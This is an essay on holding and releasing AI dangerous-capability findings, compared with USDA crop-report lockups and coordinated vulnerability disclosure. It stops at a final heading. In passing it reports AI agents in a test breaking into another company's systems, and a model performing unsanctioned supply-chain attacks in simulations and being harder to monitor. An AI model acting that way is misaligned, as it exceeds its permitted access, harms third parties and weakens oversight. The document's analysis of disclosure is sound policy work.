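# How to hold, share and release dangerous-capability findings about AI models: lessons from crop and jobs report lockups

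## What an evaluation finding is, and what early disclosure can do

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as mounting a cyberattack or helping to make a weapon. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests, as do the contractors they hire and government AI safety institutes. The resulting finding consists of the scores, the judgement people draw from them, and the transcripts and methods behind both. Developers usually publish their findings in a system card, a technical document released with the model that describes its test results and safeguards.

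Weeks can pass between the first test run and the system card, and during that time only some people know the finding. Governments have managed a similar gap with their crop and jobs figures since at least 1905, when a US official's signals to a cotton trader were exposed. They introduced the lockup, a sealed room or period in which people may see unreleased figures but cannot communicate with anyone outside until publication.

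An AI evaluation finding is less settled than a crop estimate. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that an evaluation sets only a lower bound on a model's abilities. Success proves that the model has an ability, but failure may mean that the testers did not draw it out. On one set of hacking tasks, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the memory flaws. Other researchers then gave it better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A finding that a model did not cross a threshold is therefore much less conclusive than a finding that it did, and anyone who acts on an early leak of a negative finding may be relying on a result that further testing will soon overturn.

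### From the first test run to the system card

The 2026 case of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is unusually well documented. OpenAI's own testers were the first to have the finding. Over a few days in early August, their evaluations showed large gains in coding and hacking, and on the night of August 6 the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

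OpenAI told the public the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios published a story marked "Exclusive" the same day, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), which suggests but does not prove that a reporter knew in advance. According to Axios, OpenAI staff had told a security conference earlier that week that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security. The hint was ambiguous because OpenAI was then tightening its controls after AI agents in one of its tests had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

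More people then saw the model or some of the findings. Irregular, a security company, ran three suites of hacking tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested the model's knowledge of biology, and four private firms looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. OpenAI had also announced that it would test the model with government agencies and selected safety organisations. Astra had found flaws in software, and the people who maintain that software received reports of them. Inside the company, a Safety Advisory Group received a confidential report on safeguards and made a recommendation, and the leadership decided to release the model.

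On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a firm judgement that the model met the Critical threshold. It published the evidence two days later in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and kept revising the card during September. It rewrote parts of the alignment section, and it corrected the scores on a health benchmark because it had configured the test wrongly.

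The developer largely decides where a safety institute enters this sequence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 included the UK AI Security Institute's results from a cyber range, a mock network for practising attacks. But *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Developers also choose how many of their own people know about a finding. When Anthropic blacked out parts of a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it let an internal stress-testing team and its technical employees more broadly read the full text, and promised it to some external reviewers. That is a far larger group than the people who ran the tests.

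### The parts of a finding

The headline result is the number or judgement that outsiders would act on. For Astra it was a single word. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary released with the card, gives that word in its second sentence and includes no benchmark tables. The word is all a trader or a minister needs, while an attacker learns from it only that a search for new flaws is likely to be worthwhile.

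Scores carry more information but also mislead more easily. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that this figure is too high because the model may have seen the flaws in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one that it remembered. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks these results down by difficulty and shows that success on the easy challenges rose from 14% to 63%. A leak of only the ExploitBench score would make the model look more capable than the full results suggest, while a leak of only the hardened-target result would make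 it look harmless.

The transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did, are more directly dangerous. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra worked for 29 hours on a widely used browser and produced a working attack, though on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The transcript contains the attack itself, which a score would record only as one success. OpenAI therefore published how long the work took but withheld the product names, the configurations and how the exploits worked.

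Disclosing the test method does slower damage. SRE-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the card, uses 19 privately written programs so that no model can have seen them in training. Once the programs circulate, a high score may reflect only memorization. Some test methods could also serve as instructions for an attack. OpenAI keeps its detailed scenarios for biological attacks out of the card as information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could enable harm, although it showed them to a few trusted outsiders.

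The last part is any unfixed weakness that the test exposed, usually in someone else's product. In its runs, Irregular found a flaw that lets a person without a login read and change data in a widely used cloud database system. The maintainers need to learn of such a flaw early because only they can repair it. Early disclosure to anyone else is more harmful for this part of a finding than for any other. The parts can also be released at different times. When OpenAI announced the Critical result on September 1, it was still reporting two newly found flaws to their maintainers.

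### Trading, misuse and pressure

Events in December 2026 gave an idea of the money involved. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said the discoveries were made in "recent months" and that the companies had promptly told the US government, which alluded to them in a public warning on December 2. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell 29%, from a peak of $61,243 on December 1 to $43,303 on December 5, according to *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026) attributes the fall to fears about encryption. Anyone at the companies or in government who knew on December 1 what was coming could have sold Bitcoin that day.

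Cryptocurrency is only the most visible case. Anyone able to bet against a company's shares could profit from a day's warning that a model can break into one of its products. A rival developer would gain from learning that a competitor's launch was about to be delayed. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, offer a cheaper way to profit. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes growing concern about wagers by people connected to the event they are betting on. An OpenAI employee who heard the conclusion on the night of August 6 would have had a few hours' advantage in a market on Astra's release date, or four weeks' advantage if the company had waited for the system card.

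A secret loses its value to traders once the headline is public, but an attacker can use the details of a weakness for as long as it remains. For a software flaw, that may be until the maker issues a patch and customers install it. For cryptography it means years, and even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have hurried, plan to finish replacing their own only in the first half of 2027. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the two companies will not publish their methods, and *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that they are restricting access to the research. Keeping the methods secret gives defenders less time than it might seem to, because "American labs are not the only research labs", as the companies pointed out, and a rival who knows that a weakness exists has a good reason to look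 for it.

Pressure is the hardest of the three harms to observe. Anyone who sees a finding before publication can ask for softer wording or a later date, or can publish a favourable account first. Threshold judgements are especially open to pressure because somebody has to weigh, for example, a perfect benchmark score against Irregular's failures on hardened targets. In its September 1 announcement, OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model to date" and did not mention that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, which readers learned from the card on September 3. This is a mild case, since the gap was only two days and the bad news was fifth in a list of seven at the front of the card, but the company controlled the order of events. The cryptography statement raises a similar difficulty, since Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government closely "on what to disclose and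 when". There were good security reasons to do so, but an outsider cannot tell whether such a consultation protects security or is used to soften or delay a finding.

### The cost of waiting

Withholding a finding also does harm, and the people harmed do not know it. In the months when two companies and the government knew about the cryptographic weaknesses, every bank and hospital that relied on the same mathematics was planning to replace it on an old timetable. Earlier publication would have given them a head start, but it might have given attackers one too.

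Users can be in the same position. When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it described the model as better aligned than its predecessor. On September 28 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through the software it depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two claims rest on different tests and can both be true. For the 25 days between them, customers and lawmakers had OpenAI's account but not the institute's. The institute may have needed that time to do the work, so the dates are not evidence that it withheld the result.

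Tying publication to a product launch creates a further gap, because a company can use a model internally for months or never sell it at all. Developers can publish without a launch, as Anthropic did when it decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's capabilities but still published a system card. Other developers don't have to do the same, and government testers can also stop publishing, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did.

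### Four kinds of secrecy

People use "confidential" for arrangements that work quite differently. Four matter here.

| Kind | What keeps the information in | What ends the secrecy | Does publication have to follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockup | A sealed room or a cut in communications | A release time that everyone knows in advance | Yes |
| Embargo | A promise, with loss of future access for those who break it | A set time | No; the source can postpone or withdraw |
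| Classification | Criminal law and security clearances | An official decision to declassify | No |
| Trade secrecy | Contracts, access controls and civil law | The owner's choice, a leak or a rival's discovery | No |

The last column is the most important. A lockup combines a commitment that nobody outside learns the figure before the release time with a commitment that everybody can learn it then. The second commitment provides much of the protection against pressure. An official who dislikes a jobs figure cannot quietly withhold it, because the public knows when it is due. A fixed release time also limits how long an insider's knowledge is valuable. Without one, a lockup is ordinary secrecy, which protects an embarrassed institution just as well as it protects the public.

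AI developers mostly hold their findings as trade secrets. On September 1 OpenAI promised further details "at launch" and a launch "soon", but gave no date for either. Part of the reason is practical. A statistical agency knows its release dates a year ahead, whereas a developer finds a dangerous capability only when somebody runs the right test, and the details may have to wait for another company to write a patch. Neither is much of an obstacle to publishing the headline result. In August OpenAI published a provisional one within a day of reaching it, before it had finished its tests or settled its safeguards.

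## How the crop report lockup works

Every month in the growing season, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) forecasts how much corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton American farmers will harvest. The forecasts can affect billions of dollars in commodities trading, so anyone who sees one early can profit. USDA's system for preventing this dates from a scandal over cotton, then the country's most politically sensitive crop.

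### The cotton leak of 1905

In the early 1900s the department's Bureau of Statistics collected cotton figures from as many as six groups of informants, including county correspondents, cotton ginners and bankers. The bureau brought these figures together only shortly before publication, according to *Safeguarding America's Agricultural Statistics* (Allen, 2007), a history by a senior official of the agency that now does this work. Three officials, led by the bureau chief John Hyde, then compared the figures and settled the estimate. While clerks typed the report and prepared the telegrams that would carry it across the country at noon, the three officials were free to leave the building. The cotton exchanges stopped trading for an hour at noon on report days, but a trader who had the figure at eleven could still act on it before trading stopped.

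One of the three, Edwin S. Holmes, had a partner in New York, a cotton trader named Louis Van Riper. Once the officials had set an estimate, Holmes would meet Van Riper and tell him the figure. *A Rascal Free* (1905), a newspaper account of the official investigation, quotes an August 1904 letter, signed only "H", that urged Van Riper to sell. The writer said the bureau was about to show a slight decline that nobody expected, and "it will send things down like fury". Holmes told investigators that in February 1905 Van Riper had paid him $73,000 in cash for a share in an Idaho mining property. Van Riper said that he had never seen the property, and that Holmes wanted a contract to explain having so much money.

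Rumours of insider trading were already circulating in 1904. Hyde did not believe them, but he ordered the three officials to stay in the work area until the report was out, to demonstrate the system's integrity. This was the first locked-door rule, and Holmes got round it by signalling with a window blind. He and Van Riper estimated the likely figure in advance. If the real figure was close to their estimate, Holmes raised the blind to the middle of the window. If it was higher or lower, he moved the blind according to an agreed scale. Keeping Holmes in the room did little to prevent leaks because he needed to convey only one number.

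The acreage report of June 2, 1905 led to the scheme's exposure. According to Allen, Holmes had already sent his signal when a colleague asked the group to reconsider, and they changed the figure. Van Riper, who had traded on the old one, complained in a telegram that the published report was "fraudulent", which revealed that he had known a different number beforehand. In the newspaper account from that July, Van Riper told a former employee about his dealings with Holmes, and the employee told the secretary of the Southern Cotton Association, who told the Secretary of Agriculture, James Wilson. Wilson called in the Secret Service. Van Riper testified that he had talked because he heard that Holmes and his associates meant to manipulate the June report. The two accounts are compatible, since a trader who had just lost money on a changed figure might well want to talk. In both, the department's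 own controls caught nothing, and the leak surfaced because a participant complained, about ten months after it began.

Holmes may have altered figures as well as leaking them. Investigators found changes, apparently in his handwriting, in a field agent's report from October 1903. He had run the bureau for months that season while Hyde was in Europe. Wilson dismissed him for "juggling" the figures. Punishing him was harder, because no law prohibited insider trading and the US attorney in Washington thought that no criminal charge would stand. Prosecutors took several years to conclude the case, and Holmes was fined $5,000.

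Wilson changed the procedure immediately. Agents in the field now sent their reports on market-sensitive crops under seal to the Secretary, who kept them closed until the day of publication. The bureau held the figures from Texas and Georgia, two of the largest cotton states, separately. Three special field agents replaced the previous one. They covered different states and were forbidden to communicate with each other. The Madison County Record (1905), a North Carolina weekly, says that for the first report under the new rules, Hyde, assistant secretary Willet Hays and several experts spent the day in a locked room with the telephones disconnected, while somebody watched the windows.

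Hyde soon resigned, and Hays, who took over, replaced the permanent panel of three with a group of eight, four in Washington and four from the states. He had four of them set the estimates for each major report, so an official who wanted to sell figures could no longer count on being in the room for every report. This group became the Crop Reporting Board, which USDA now calls the Agricultural Statistics Board.

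### From encrypted estimates to open doors

The National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS), the part of USDA that now produces the reports, begins collecting data around the start of the month. Its staff telephone farmers, and field workers measure crops at randomly chosen spots. Each state office analyses its own results, recommends an estimate, encrypts it and sends it to Washington. According to NASS's *Questions and Answers about Statistical Reporting Procedures*, nobody decrypts these estimates until the lockup area is secure.

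Staff secure the lockup area around midnight. An officer stands at the one entrance in use, and staff lock the other doors and turn on their alarms. They cut the telephone and internet connections. They also pull down opaque window shades that run in metal tracks and close each one with a tamper-resistant seal. The journalist Roger Bernard, who watched the procedure in 2007, explains in *Under Lock And Key* that only the person who sealed a shade may open it, and that the shades also block wireless signals.

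Everyone who enters hands over phones and other wireless devices and signs a statement confirming they have done so. In *Indiana farmer guest of USDA report ‘lockup’* (AgriNews, 2024), a farmer who attended as a guest in August 2024 describes a room of lockers, a metal detector and a pair of doors. Inside, sensors listen for transmissions and can work out where a hidden phone is. In *USDA serious about keeping information under wraps* (The Western Producer, 2014), NASS's director of statistics, Hubert Hamer, says USDA had already caught undeclared phones. Jamming every phone in the area would be simpler, but USDA could not get permission to use the equipment, which is generally reserved for the military.

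With the room sealed, the board decrypts the state estimates. Each member studies the same data alone at a computer and recommends a figure. The chair then leads a discussion in which the members explain their reasoning and settle on a national figure. They start with this figure because it rests on the largest sample, then adjust the state estimates to fit it. Nobody outside the group working on the report may see the data, not even the head of NASS. A second body, the World Agricultural Outlook Board, uses the new crop figures to finish its own monthly supply and demand estimates before the same deadline. A print shop inside the sealed area produces the copies.

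A 1909 law requires the Secretary of Agriculture to approve the monthly crop report before publication. In practice, the Secretary or a deputy comes into the lockup and signs the report in the last half-hour or so before release, then listens to a briefing on it and cannot leave the room. NASS maintains that the briefing never changes the report. Carol House, who chaired the board in 2007, told Bernard that it was "the first time any political person has any view at all" of the contents. The Secretary still has legal power over the report, but has almost no time to use it and would have to do so in front of the board's members.

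At the release time, currently noon, USDA publishes the report and opens the doors. Reporters used to spend the last 90 minutes inside preparing their stories, until USDA ended their early access (USDA, 2018). Farmers and other guests can still attend the briefing.

Anyone who enters the lockup, even by mistake, must stay until the report is released, except in an emergency. In August 1979, a guard mistakenly admitted a man delivering soda at about 8:30 a.m., and NASS kept him until the release at 3 p.m. He had left his truck running in the courtyard, so staff told a colleague outside where it was, and the colleague turned off the engine and telephoned the man's employer. If someone leaves in an emergency, a guard must go with them and stay with them until the release. NASS has allowed this twice, both times because the condition of a relative in hospital had worsened.

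### A figure that does not exist until the room is sealed

Besides using shades and guards, NASS waits until the lockup begins to calculate the national number for its most sensitive crops, so that nobody knows it beforehand. These crops are corn, cotton, soybeans, wheat and citrus. In the preceding days, staff complete the estimates for every state except the "speculative" ones, the major producers whose figures would reveal the national total. Those figures stay encrypted until lockup.

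In 2001 the reports came out at 8:30 a.m., and the board did not finalise its forecasts until about 1 a.m. that day, according to Allen, then second in command at NASS. "The number does not exist the day before," he told Reuters in *USDA Computer Security Draws Scrutiny Of Congress* (2001). Nobody could have obtained it by bribery or burglary the previous afternoon. Secretary Wilson had concluded that Holmes, by contrast, could have given his partners roughly correct information one to three days ahead. Under the 2001 timetable, the national figure existed for about seven and a half hours before release, and everyone who knew it was behind the same guarded doors. This also makes a leak easier to investigate, because the only suspects are the people who went in.

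However, statisticians in a large farming state know their own recommendation before they encrypt it, and someone who gathered several such figures could make a good guess at the total. NASS limits this risk by giving each state office access only to its own data. Wilson applied the same reasoning to Texas and Georgia. A corrupt insider might also try to submit a false figure. The plot of the 1983 film *Trading Places* depends on a faked citrus estimate from Florida. Allen objects that the board would not simply adopt one state's answer, because it has other information to check it against.

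An AI developer could copy part of this arrangement. The judgement that a model has crossed a risk threshold draws on several sets of tests, often run by different contractors, and each team could hold only its own results until a final meeting just before publication. This works less well when one result nearly settles the question. The people who watched GPT-6 Astra produce a working attack on a browser already knew that the finding would be serious. Keeping results separate could also be dangerous. A corn forecast never calls for action before it is published, but a safety team may have to combine worrying results early to decide whether testing should continue at all.

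### Which reports get a lockup

The National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS) publishes about 425 reports a year, according to its *Security Pledge*, and protects the more sensitive ones more closely. Allen describes several forms of review. The four below differ mainly in how long the important figures exist before publication.

| Form of review | Typical reports | When the main figures exist | How NASS protects them |
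|---|---|---|---|
| Section review | Weekly broiler chickens | As a few specialists compile the report | Only staff working on the report have access |
| Review after summary | Monthly prices, quarterly farm labour | About 24 hours before release, when the board sees a complete draft | Only staff working on the report have access |
| Need-to-know board | Acreage, cattle, grain stocks, hogs | 4 to 5 days before release | Members may not discuss the figures with other staff, and lock up their papers when not using them |
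| Full lockup | Monthly crop production | Hours before release | Sealed room, with no exit and no communications |

A fifth form, for the annual survey of farm spending, exists to deal with freakish results and has little to do with secrecy.

The need-to-know reports are highly market-sensitive, but NASS cannot finish them in a night. A cattle report contains a national total, separate figures for calves and beef cows, and a breakdown by state, all of which have to agree. The board must set the national targets first so that the specialists can work through the details. If the board waited for a lockup to set them, Allen writes, several hours of work would probably yield one page of US totals. NASS could publish that page alone and release the details later, much as OpenAI announced that Astra might be "Critical" weeks before its system card. NASS has chosen instead to publish a complete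 report and to trust a small group with the totals for most of a week.

That trust depends on habits. Allen describes a board chairman who needed some cattle data late one afternoon, when only a statistical assistant, Shirley Woodruff, was left in the unit. She offered to fetch the file if he stayed where he was, but said that otherwise she would first have to lock up the papers on her desk. It is a good sign that an assistant felt able to say this to the chairman, but such habits are much weaker protection than corn data gets.

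### The White House and the calendar

USDA's crop production and supply-and-demand reports are among the government's principal economic indicators. The White House Council of Economic Advisers usually receives these indicators an hour and a half before release, but NASS and the World Agricultural Outlook Board have always refused to send anything out early. Council members may read the report in the lockup if, like everyone else there, they stay inside and don't communicate with anyone outside until release.

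NASS publishes its release dates well in advance and has rarely moved them. Allen counts three departures in the ten years or so before he wrote. In January 1996 a blizzard left more than 20 inches of snow on Washington, and reports due on the 10th and 11th came out on the 16th. The second delay followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, which came the day before a scheduled release. The large states had not yet sent in their estimates. The chairs of the two boards told everyone to stop work, save their files and shut down the computers, and they released the reports on September 14. On both occasions NASS gave everyone two days' notice of the new date, so that no trader would learn of it before the others. (In 2004 it published a day early, because the planned date had become a day of mourning for Ronald Reagan.)

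Both delays ran past the 12th of the month, the 1909 law's deadline for the monthly crop report. But only events as visible as a blizzard or a terrorist attack held back a report.

### Penalties for disclosure

Congress did not close the legal gap that had nearly let Holmes off until March 1909. One law it passed then makes it a crime for anyone working for the United States to disclose crop information before its scheduled release. The penalty is a fine, imprisonment or both. A companion law makes it a crime for an official to knowingly compile or issue false crop statistics, which was the other accusation against Holmes. The fines were originally capped at $10,000 for early disclosure and $5,000 for false statistics, but Congress removed both caps in 1994.

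NASS often quotes a different penalty, of up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, for revealing a farmer's survey answers, such as what that farmer had planted. This penalty comes from a general federal law on the confidentiality of statistical data. A separate 1985 statute bars NASS from releasing anything that would identify an individual farm and shields survey responses from subpoena. Staff sign a confidentiality form covering this information every year. An employee who told a trader the national corn yield would instead be breaking the 1909 law.

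### How secure the century was

Allen's history is subtitled *A Century of Successful and Secure Procedures, 1905-2005*. That claim rests largely on the fact that no similar case has come to light since Holmes, which is weak evidence because Holmes was caught only when a participant talked. In 1904 the man in charge was sure that rumours of leaks were wrong, and Bernard noted in 2007 that such rumours still circulated in the markets.

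In 2001 two USDA computer specialists, Kirkland Williams and Sylvia Hammond, wrote to the chairman of the Senate agriculture committee that some NASS managers relied on passwords alone to protect the system. They warned that an intruder with little skill could alter crop data undetected, and that nothing reliably stopped people from using phones in the lockup. Allen replied that nobody was known to have got through the firewall, and that monitoring would probably expose any tampering with the state figures. The USDA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal auditor, also reported significant weaknesses in NASS's information security that year.

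The auditors later reviewed the lockup itself, and the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2014) summarises their findings. One of them carried a mobile phone into the sealed area, and they saw a reporter using an iPad there. NASS had been running equipment to detect wireless signals since at least 2007, but such equipment can only find a phone that is transmitting and does not stop someone from bringing in one that is switched off. The auditors also found that NASS had no formal process for monitoring the lockup and did not supervise its contracted guards adequately. Three reports had come out early. Agri-Pulse (2014) attributes these to press articles that went out by accident before NASS had published its data, while The Western Producer mentions a fault in a USDA server.

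The same audit counted more than 4,800 vulnerabilities on 899 devices across NASS's network and reported that the agency was not acting on them. The risk of a leak is lower for the corn forecast, because a hacker who broke in the day before its release would find no national figure, and the large states' estimates would be encrypted. The cattle and hog reports lack this protection because their totals exist for days before release. In either case, an intruder could do harm by falsifying data. The auditors' summary describes security gaps and accidents but does not identify anyone who used them to trade.

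NASS replied that it had dealt with 3,900 of the vulnerabilities, which left at least 900, and that it would revise its lockup procedures by October 2014. It had agreed with the auditors on 14 of their 17 recommendations. It also bought a device to screen everyone who entered, because people had brought phones in despite signing a promise not to. The farmer who visited in 2024 had also been a guest in about 1996. He remembered much the same process from the first visit, except that he did not think he had brought a phone to hand over.

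## Sorting findings by what their disclosure would do

A crop forecast does harm only while some people have it and others do not. The Department of Agriculture can therefore guard the whole report until noon and then publish all of it. Some parts of an AI finding stay dangerous after everyone has them, so a developer has to divide the finding before deciding how to guard it. Some parts can go public at the release time, some should wait until someone fixes the weakness they reveal, and some should go only to named recipients.

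### A test for each part

A developer can sort the parts by asking who could act on each one, how fast they could act, and whether time reduces the harm.

Traders and rivals who see a headline result early could act on it within minutes. Their advantage ends when the result is published, so delay only gives them longer to use it. Part of a finding belongs in the public release if it would do little harm once everyone had it.

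An attacker could use an unfixed software flaw within hours or days, and would gain as much from a public announcement as from a leak. Delaying disclosure helps in this case if someone is using the time to fix the flaw. A developer that withholds a finding for this reason should be able to name the people working on the fix and say roughly when they will finish. Otherwise the delay has no end date and amounts to keeping the finding secret.

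Other parts of a finding describe problems that won't be fixed soon. A detailed scenario for a biological attack might take months to carry out, but it will be no safer to publish next year. Only people who can use it to prepare a defense should receive it. An agency that prepares for outbreaks could plan against the scenario, whereas a minister who wants to know how serious the finding is needs only the main conclusion.

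| Part of the finding | Who could act on it, and how fast | Does waiting reduce the harm? | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Traders and rivals, within minutes | No, it lengthens their head start | Everyone, at the release time |
| Scores | Traders and rivals, within minutes; customers, over weeks | No | Everyone, at the release time, with the limits of each test |
| Flaw in another company's product, and any transcript containing the attack | Attackers, within hours or days | Yes, once users install a fix | The maintainer at once, the public after the fix |
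| Working jailbreak | Any user, immediately | Yes, if the developer can block it | The developer at once, the public after the fix |
| Private test questions | Developers who train on them, over months | No, the test is useful only while they stay secret | Named testers |
| Attack method that no patch can stop | Skilled attackers, over weeks or months | Slowly, if at all | Named recipients who can prepare a defence |

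One document often contains several of these parts. OpenAI could publish how long Astra's browser attack took and withhold the exploit only because it sorted each part of the transcript separately.

### What carries over from software security

Keeping a flaw private until it is fixed is standard practice in computer security, where it is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker writes a patch, and then they publish. The finder usually sets a deadline and publishes when it passes, even if the patch isn't finished, because a maker under no pressure may leave the flaw unfixed. This practice depends on there being a maker who can fix the flaw. The patch also gives them an obvious time to publish.

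O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed adapting the practice to AI. The proposal covers abilities that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as automated hacking or help for non-experts making biological weapons, but that may also have defensive uses. "Finders", such as developers and independent researchers, would report an ability to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can respond, to give them as much time as possible before the public finds out. Governments could use that time to secure vulnerable systems, and companies that rent out computing power could tighten their security.

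The scheme fits hacking best. In one of the paper's two worked examples, a developer discovers a model's hacking ability before release, and the government and AI companies then use that ability to defend critical infrastructure. Each flaw the model finds has a maintainer who can patch it, so most of the work is ordinary vulnerability disclosure on a larger scale.

It fits the ability itself much less well. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still has the ability, and another company may build a model with the same ability a few months later. In the second worked example, improvements to an open-source tool for designing biological molecules make it considerably more useful for designing pathogens, and nobody can recall every copy. O’Brien and colleagues suggest that governments could track progress and gradually develop countermeasures. That is sensible,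 but a finding kept secret until the countermeasures are ready could stay secret for years. Since there is no patch to mark the end of the wait, somebody has to choose a date for disclosing the finding.

Often there is also no obvious person to tell. O'Brien and colleagues found that no agency was clearly responsible for risks such as a model acting autonomously or deceiving people, and they wanted Congress or the President to assign that responsibility. Many of the experts they interviewed complained that definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. A company unsure of the definition might report too little, or it might report everything to avoid liability and swamp the coordinator. In other cases there are too many people to tell. A developer can report a flaw in one database privately to its maintainer, but if every bank, hospital and website has to act, the developer cannot notify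 them all without notifying the public.

### Results before and after safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block dangerous answers. Tests without these safeguards estimate what the model can do, and tests with them estimate what an ordinary user can get it to do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish both because either result alone can mislead. If a finished model refuses every request for help with a weapon, readers can't tell whether it would be able to help without its safeguards, which matters if somebody steals the model or finds a jailbreak. A model that answers every such request may be harmless if its answers are useless, but the developer will need better safeguards before building a more capable one.

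Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had published and found that few reported test results both with and without safeguards. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with its safeguards on, but a Google service let customers retrain versions of the model in ways that could remove them. Meta publicly described its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in a single sentence that did not make clear which version it had tested. OpenAI did better, giving detailed results for both versions of its o1 model. Outside testers, including the UK's safety institute, had mostly examined models with safeguards on.

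The two kinds of result also need different handling. If testers find a jailbreak, the developer can try to block it, so coordinated disclosure works much as it does for software. The developer can publish the overall failure rate at the release time and the jailbreak itself once it no longer works. A capability found in tests without safeguards can't be repaired this way, and the result gives an early indication of what people will be able to do when another developer releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards or none.

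Bowen and colleagues say companies should at least tell the public which capability thresholds a model crossed. Companies that can't publish the methods and full results for security reasons should give them to government bodies such as safety institutes. An announcement that a model has a dangerous ability does show attackers that it is worth stealing, but they can guess as much about any leading model, and customers and governments need to know how much depends on the safeguards.

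OpenAI, for example, planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The "Critical" judgement therefore described abilities that most customers would not receive. Anyone who applied it to the public product would have overestimated what an ordinary user could do with that product.

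### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 were especially hard to sort, because almost everyone who uses the internet depends on the affected cryptography. The companies told the US government first, on dates they have not published. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then learned of the weaknesses from its American partner through classified channels. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects and delivers many websites, wrote in a post, "Yes, we were briefed on something." *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the post. Whether the NCSC or Cloudflare learned first is not public.

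The public found out on December 2, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued two messages that were hard to reconcile. In a notice to the operators of the government's most sensitive networks, it told them to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It described the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, as "a significant threat". But in a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA wrote that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call for a faster move the same day. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes a mathematician who works on cryptography calling such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

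Bad timing caused part of the confusion. On November 30 Anthropic had published unrelated research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum methods, and many readers assumed that the NSA was referring to it. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, corrected this on December 3. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse told journalists the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but would not identify them. He expected only states, not ordinary criminals, to be able to exploit it. Britain kept its end-of-2030 deadline for moving its highest-priority systems.

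When Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on December 5 that the findings were theirs, they withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their own models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such safeguards are as close as a developer can come to patching a capability, but they have no effect on anyone else's models.

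Bitcoin uses elliptic curves, one of the older kinds of cryptography, to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. On December 3 its price fell by almost 14%, to its lowest level since August 2024, before recovering slightly, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reported that it dropped below $41,000 early on December 5, about half its November 4 level. The warning cannot explain the whole fall, because Bitcoin had already dropped from roughly $80,000 to about $61,000 by December 1, and investors were also worried about rising interest rates.

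The companies' own statement later that day had much less effect. Bitcoin's price rose about 3% but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Bitcoin's owners most needed to know whether the flaws affected elliptic curves, and the companies had not told them.

Some owners seem to have used the first warning to protect themselves. Within hours, four wallets inactive since Bitcoin's first year each sent 50 bitcoins to newer, more secure types of address, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes.

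### What a warning gives away

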